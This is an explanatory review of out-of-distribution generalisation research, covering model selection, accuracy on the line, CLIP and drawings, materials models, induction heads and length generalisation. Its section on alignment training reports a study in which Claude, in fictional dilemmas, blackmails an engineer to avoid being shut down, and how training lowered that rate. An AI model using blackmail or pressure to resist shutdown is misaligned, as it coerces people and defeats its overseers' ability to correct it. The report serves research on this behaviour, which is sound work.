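The new method uses each existing score to select one version of each adaptation method. It averages the predictions of the selected versions and picks the version that agrees most with this average. This works if the selected versions make different mistakes. If most of them confuse the same two conditions, the method will tend to pick a version that does the same.

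The first row probably overstates the loss from having no labels. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on the same target data that the oracle used to choose the best of 1,350 versions, so part of that version's score will be due to luck.

Target labels can also influence results in domain generalisation when researchers follow DomainBed's rules. Yu, Zhang and colleagues show in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) that researchers can use target results to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins. They also found that information can leak through the images used for pretraining. They propose testing each trained model on several target domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that suit all of them. In one test on DomainNet, choosing with target labels raised accuracy by 0.82 points with one target domain and by 0.53 points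 with three. In a test on another image dataset, the advantage fell from 0.49 points to 0.10.

### Does familiar accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because models' source and target accuracies, suitably transformed, fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Some have concluded from this that unstable features rarely matter in practice. If so, developers could concentrate on source accuracy, which they can measure, and would have little need for methods like IRM.

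*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern is instead evidence of a flaw in the benchmarks. A shift can expose a model's reliance on an unstable feature only if the feature changes enough to lower the model's accuracy.

Suppose one classifier uses only an animal's shape and is right 75% of the time everywhere, because many of the photos are blurred. Another uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. If 90% of the source animals and 80% of the target animals stand on their usual background, the background classifier is right 90% of the time in the source and 80% in the target, so it beats the shape classifier in both. The benchmark then shows accuracy on the line and rewards reliance on the background, which it was meant to detect. The shape classifier does better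 in the target only if fewer than 75% of the animals there stand on their usual background.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building better tests from events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

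The issue matters most where a rare mistake is serious. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could do well on X-rays from another hospital if they also include treated patients, and still miss the untreated patients who need it most.

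If a benchmark shows accuracy on the line and its target resembles the conditions of actual use, the model with the highest score is still the right one to choose. But the score doesn't show how well that model would do if the unstable feature changed more.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such failures inside existing benchmarks. The team trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the target data for examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. On Terra Incognita, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.89 over all target images, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. Images in the subset typically show animals that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the other target images look more like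 the training data, with animals centred and in daylight.

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 6% of the images.

Searching for a negative correlation could produce one through selection alone, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. These checks show that the pattern is not an accident of particular models, but they don't prove that unstable features cause it. Incorrect labels could also produce a negative correlation, since a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often, though this explanation is less likely where the subset contains three quarters of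 the data.

In the WILDS results on Camelyon17, ordinary training and two methods that use unlabelled data had nearly the same accuracy on the source hospitals, between 90.6% and 92.3%. At the target hospital, ordinary training reached 82.0%, the contrastive method 91.4% and a simple method that trains on its own predictions 67.7%. Developers could not have foreseen that last result from source accuracy.

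However, better benchmarks might not favour the specialised methods. Correlation shift, the kind of change Salaudeen and colleagues want benchmarks to include, dominates CelebA and NICO. Of the 15 methods in OoD-Bench, none clearly beat ordinary training on CelebA, and only one did on NICO.

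## Does broad pretraining remove the difference?

Broad pretraining turns many, but not all, extrapolation problems into interpolation problems. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images includes drawings and foggy scenes, which a narrow dataset may lack. When researchers removed drawings and similar pictures from such a collection, a model's accuracy on such images fell by more than half. Some accuracy remained, however, and small networks trained on varied enough examples can learn rules that work on inputs their training data could not have contained.

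### What pretraining adds to the source

Pretraining means training a model on a large general collection of data before developers train it further, or fine-tune it, for their own task. In effect, the source then includes both sets of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the company builds its pedestrian detector from a network pretrained on 400 million captioned web images, one in a thousand of which shows fog. The company's own labelled images still show only clear weather, but the pretraining images include foggy streets. The company is then in much the same position as a developer who adapts with unlabelled target data, except that nobody had to know in advance that fog would be the target. Captions such as "man crossing a foggy road" may even serve partly as labels.

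Size matters because a large dataset can contain enough examples of rare conditions to learn from. If 0.1% of the images show fog, each would need an importance weight of 1,000 to represent a target made up entirely of fog, and the effective sample would be 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is still 400,000.

Zhao writes that foundation models, as broadly pretrained models are usually called, "sharpen the question rather than removing it". They often transfer better, but people still use them on distributions that differ from the training mixture. If a pretrained model does well on what looks like a new kind of input, the pretraining data may have covered it, or the model may have learned a rule that holds outside the data. Which explanation is right matters for inputs that are not on the web.

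### Image models without drawings

OpenAI trained the model CLIP on web images and their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet's photographs, and many researchers took this as a sign of out-of-distribution generalisation.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested whether the web data had simply included enough drawings. They started with about 200 million captioned images and labelled 19,000 by hand, mainly as "natural" (with fine texture, as in photographs) or "rendition" (with flat or simplified texture, as in sketches, paintings and clip art). They used these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest, with thresholds strict enough to be right 98% of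 the time on validation images. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested them on photos and renditions, after removing misplaced images from the test sets.

| Training data (57 million images in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
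| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photos. The random web images probably included only 4.5 to 8 million clear renditions, yet they worked almost as well as 16 million. However, they also contained many ambiguous pictures.

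These results also explain why CLIP still did well on drawings in a 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and others, even after they removed training images that closely resembled the test images. Based on the new classifiers, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the style of the test images was still well inside the support of the training data.

Training on natural images alone still gave 17.8% accuracy on renditions, far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes. Models that started with more natural images also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy, so training on photos helps with recognising drawings. A little of the 17.8% may come from renditions left in the training data. The classifier used to select natural images was right about 95% of the time on a separate test set, so two or three million of the 57 million images may not have been clean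 photographs.

More photos did not close the gap: with training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, the photo-only models reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random web images on most rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger scales. This is an extrapolation, but the ratio hardly changed over a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes, which is fairly good evidence.

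### Images that pretraining already handles

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether domain generalisation methods add anything beyond pretraining. Using a CLIP model and five of the DomainBed datasets, they gave every test image an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the image and of its correct label before any fine-tuning. They dropped images with scores below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the written label, and split the rest into two groups at 0.21.

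| Model (average accuracy over five datasets) | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary training made the pretrained model worse, probably because it overwrote useful features. Methods that limit this damage did much better. On the test sets before the split, CLIPood, one such method, reached 78.1% and ordinary training 65.5%, a far bigger gap than any in the original DomainBed study. CORAL, which aligns domains, scored only 65.0%, so the gains seem to come from protecting pretrained features rather than from alignment. The comparison is less even than DomainBed's, because Teterwak and colleagues used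 the settings each method's inventors recommended instead of tuning all methods equally.

CLIPood's accuracy was 28 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. The accuracy of the model trained on the target was 15 points lower, so about half of CLIPood's drop reflects harder pictures, such as those where the object is small. The rest of the drop suggests that the source domains did not supply what pretraining lacked. The clearest case is the poorly aligned wildlife photos in Terra Incognita, where the model trained on the target reached 83.2% and CLIPood 19.9%, so the photos contained enough information to identify the animals.

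The alignment score measures how closely the pretrained model already links a picture to its correct label, so one would expect it to predict accuracy. It does not measure coverage directly. Teterwak and colleagues also tried a measure closer to coverage, the similarity between each test image and its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images, but it predicted accuracy only weakly. Evidently, having a similar picture in the training data isn't enough if the model did not learn to connect it with the right word.

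### Materials that only look new

Whether a test lies outside the training data also depends on how a model represents its inputs. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, studied this in models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. They built over 700 tests, each leaving out a group of materials from training, such as every material containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

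Most of these tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time from a large database, a graph neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in energy for 85% of the elements. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68%. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main failures.

To see why, Li and colleagues compressed the models' representations of the materials to two dimensions and estimated the density of training data around each test material. They counted a material as covered if this density exceeded a fixed threshold. The table combines results from three databases.

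| Materials left out of training | Share of them in covered regions |
|---|---|
| Those with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
| Those with magnesium | 76% |
| Those with oxygen | 13% |
| Those with hydrogen | 13% |

For oxygen, the model explained over 90% of the variation among the covered materials and almost none among the rest. Other researchers had described success on materials with five or more elements as an ability that emerges with scale. This analysis suggests that the success came from interpolation, and simple decision trees could also achieve it.

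Much of this coverage comes from the representation. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a left-out element often falls between others with similar properties. Even with only six neighbouring metals and about 1,200 structures, decision trees predicted a left-out metal nearly as well as metals in the training data. A language model that treated chemical names as separate words did worst in most tests that left out an element, perhaps because nothing in its input showed which elements were alike.

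The density measure needs some caution because compression to two dimensions can make extrapolation look like interpolation, as Balestriero and colleagues showed, and because the threshold is a choice. Errors were larger on average where density was low, but not for every material.

More training data helped only where the existing data already covered the test materials. For materials with five or more elements, errors fell steadily as training sets grew. For hydrogen compounds, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million structures made the average error roughly five times as large. The predictions were mostly too high but still ranked the compounds moderately well, with a 0.7 correlation with the true energies. A simple correction fitted to some labelled hydrogen compounds might therefore remove much of the error.

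Some of the harm from extra data may come from model selection. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports that, on several datasets with natural shifts, more training data made neural networks more accurate on familiar data but less accurate on shifted data. This happened when researchers used familiar data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation data resembled the shifted test data, the networks improved as the training set grew. Li and colleagues chose settings using a random sample of familiar materials, so their curves may partly reflect the same problem.

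### How language models apply rules to new symbols

Language models can sometimes solve problems that use symbols in roles they don't normally have. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trace this ability to two simple operations working together.

Suppose a text contains the tokens A, B, C and later A, B again, and the model should continue with C. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has attention heads, which let each position in the text collect information from earlier positions. The model copies C in two steps.

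1. A head in an early layer passes information from each token to the position after it. The position of C now carries a mark meaning "the token before me was B".
2. A head in a later layer starts from the second B and looks for a position whose mark matches B. It finds C and raises the probability that C comes next. This is an induction head.

Neither step depends on what B and C are, so the same procedure works for any tokens. But the later head must read the mark in the form in which the earlier head wrote it. The network stores information at each position as a vector, and each head reads from and writes to only some directions in the vector space. Song and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to copy repeated segments, and the two heads' directions suddenly became aligned after about 2,000 training steps. Errors on unfamiliar sequences dropped at the same time. A one-layer transformer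 never learned the copying rule.

The training segments were 10 to 19 tokens long, with some tokens much more common than others, while the test segments were 25 tokens long, with all tokens equally common. The source distribution technically covers these tests, because the random tokens around a training segment could by chance extend the repetition to 25 tokens. But this is too unlikely for importance weighting to help, so the success still depended on the rule.

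The network learned the rule only when its training data was varied enough. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise the segments if the pool was small enough. With slightly larger pools, it learned the rule, but more slowly than with much larger ones.

To test larger pretrained models, Song and colleagues replaced names and category labels in prompts with arbitrary symbols, then switched off 50 induction heads. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off 50 random heads did, but it hardly changed accuracy on ordinary versions of the prompts. Perhaps a model can answer ordinary prompts from memorised facts but needs the copying procedure for the altered ones. They also wrote school mathematics problems in which symbols such as "@%" stood for people and objects. Llama 2 with 70 billion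 parameters solved 87% of these. It solved 10% with 250 induction heads switched off, and 76% with 250 random heads switched off.

Many of these heads share one small set of directions, which Song and colleagues call a common bridge representation. In most of the models, this subspace had a twentieth of the full dimensions. When they restricted the attention calculation of a quarter of all heads to it, copying accuracy fell only mildly. When they removed it, accuracy collapsed. Here the overlap arises inside the network, which marks unfamiliar symbols in the same subspace as familiar words, so later heads can use the marks in the usual way.

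The mathematics test is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. The symbols occur in ordinary text, and only their use as names is new. The problems also came from 12 templates based on a public benchmark, so the training data may have included the reasoning steps.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to read an example with the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and complete the pattern. In some training sets, half of the tokens appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role. The test then reversed the roles, which produced sequences with zero probability in training. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test despite being accurate on familiar sequences, while those trained with larger vocabularies succeeded.

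This is probably because one rule is easier to learn than separate facts about thousands of tokens. Li and Webb also found that, with 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two produced a much stronger internal representation of the abstract roles. Plain networks without attention depended on variety in the same way, so the effect doesn't require a transformer. In this small task at least, broad coverage of the tokens led the networks to learn a rule that worked outside the training support, so coverage and extrapolation can both be part of the explanation.

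### Problems longer than those in training

Length gives a clearer boundary, because researchers can train on short problems and test on long ones. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, collected over 23 million propositional logic statements with their proofs. They trained models to judge statements with short proofs and tested them on statements that need longer ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well on what the researchers call the broad and shallow parts of the collection, but on the narrow and deep parts they did worse than models that answered directly. Written reasoning breaks a problem into familiar steps, but it also makes the text longer, and a very long text can be unfamiliar to the model.

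*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports an experiment that separates these effects. One model wrote its whole calculation as a single text, while a recursive model solved each subproblem in a fresh call with its own short text. Both were trained on calculations below a fixed length (595 tokens in one version) and were nearly perfect on new calculations below that limit. Above it, the single-text model's accuracy dropped sharply. The recursive model's accuracy stayed high and declined only on the longest calculations, where some of the separate texts were longer than any in training.

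*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar result for Sudoku. The total reasoning was orders of magnitude longer than in training, but each segment stayed about the same length. The paper treats this as a much simpler task than true length generalisation, which remains difficult to achieve reliably. In both cases the whole problem was new but made of familiar pieces, as in the compositional theories of extrapolation. A person or a program also had to choose how to divide the problem so that the pieces stayed familiar.

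### Alignment training as a test case

Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, faces the same difficulty because developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged across three such tests.

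The direct remedy was training on similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. About 10,000 examples reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with more of these examples, 85 million tokens in all. But training on examples so similar to the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

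A dataset of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better, even though the model itself has no tools and no temptation in them. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on them did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

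The model may have learned principles and applied them to a new kind of situation. It was trained to give advice in conversation, then tested on acting alone with tools. Its pretraining also finished before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so it could not have memorised the answers.

On the coverage reading, the pretraining text already contains a vast amount of ethical argument and fiction. Training on advice and stories may change which of these familiar patterns the model follows, without teaching it anything beyond them. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on what pretraining, including science fiction, led it to expect of an AI. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits this idea.

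The comparison between the datasets doesn't settle the question, because they differed in quality as well as in distance from the test. Claude rewrote every advice answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. A fairer comparison would apply the same rewriting to both the near-copies and the advice.

In a companion study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, because the alignment examples were compatible with more than one set of values and the earlier documents affected which set a model adopted. Labelled source data are likewise compatible with more than one rule outside their support.

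### Evidence that would separate coverage from extrapolation

The most direct test is to remove a kind of input from all of training. For alignment, this would mean pretraining one model with stories about scheming or principled AIs and another without them, then giving both the same advice conversations. If the advice helped only the model that had read the stories, coverage would be the better explanation. Such experiments are expensive. Filters also always miss some examples, so researchers should vary the filter's strictness and check whether accuracy keeps falling as fewer examples remain.

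Researchers can also test a model on inputs at increasing distances from its training data. If the model relies on similar examples, its accuracy should decline gradually with distance. If it has a rule made of separate steps, its accuracy should hold until one of the steps becomes unfamiliar, as it did for the recursive model. Researchers can strengthen this test by switching off the parts of the network that seem to carry out the rule, provided they also switch off random parts for comparison.

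If a model is learning a general rule, its errors on a missing kind of input should keep falling as the training set grows, even when none of the added data are of that kind. The hydrogen errors rose instead. Validation data need care, because the tabular results show that a poor choice of stopping point can look like a failure to generalise.

People who use a commercial model can rarely run any of these tests. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that pretraining, fine-tuning, later training and actual use each have their own distribution, which outsiders and even developers may observe only in part. It also argues that some inputs need information that no change to a model's weights could supply. For example, a question about a law passed yesterday may use only familiar words and reasoning, but the model still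 has to look up the law.
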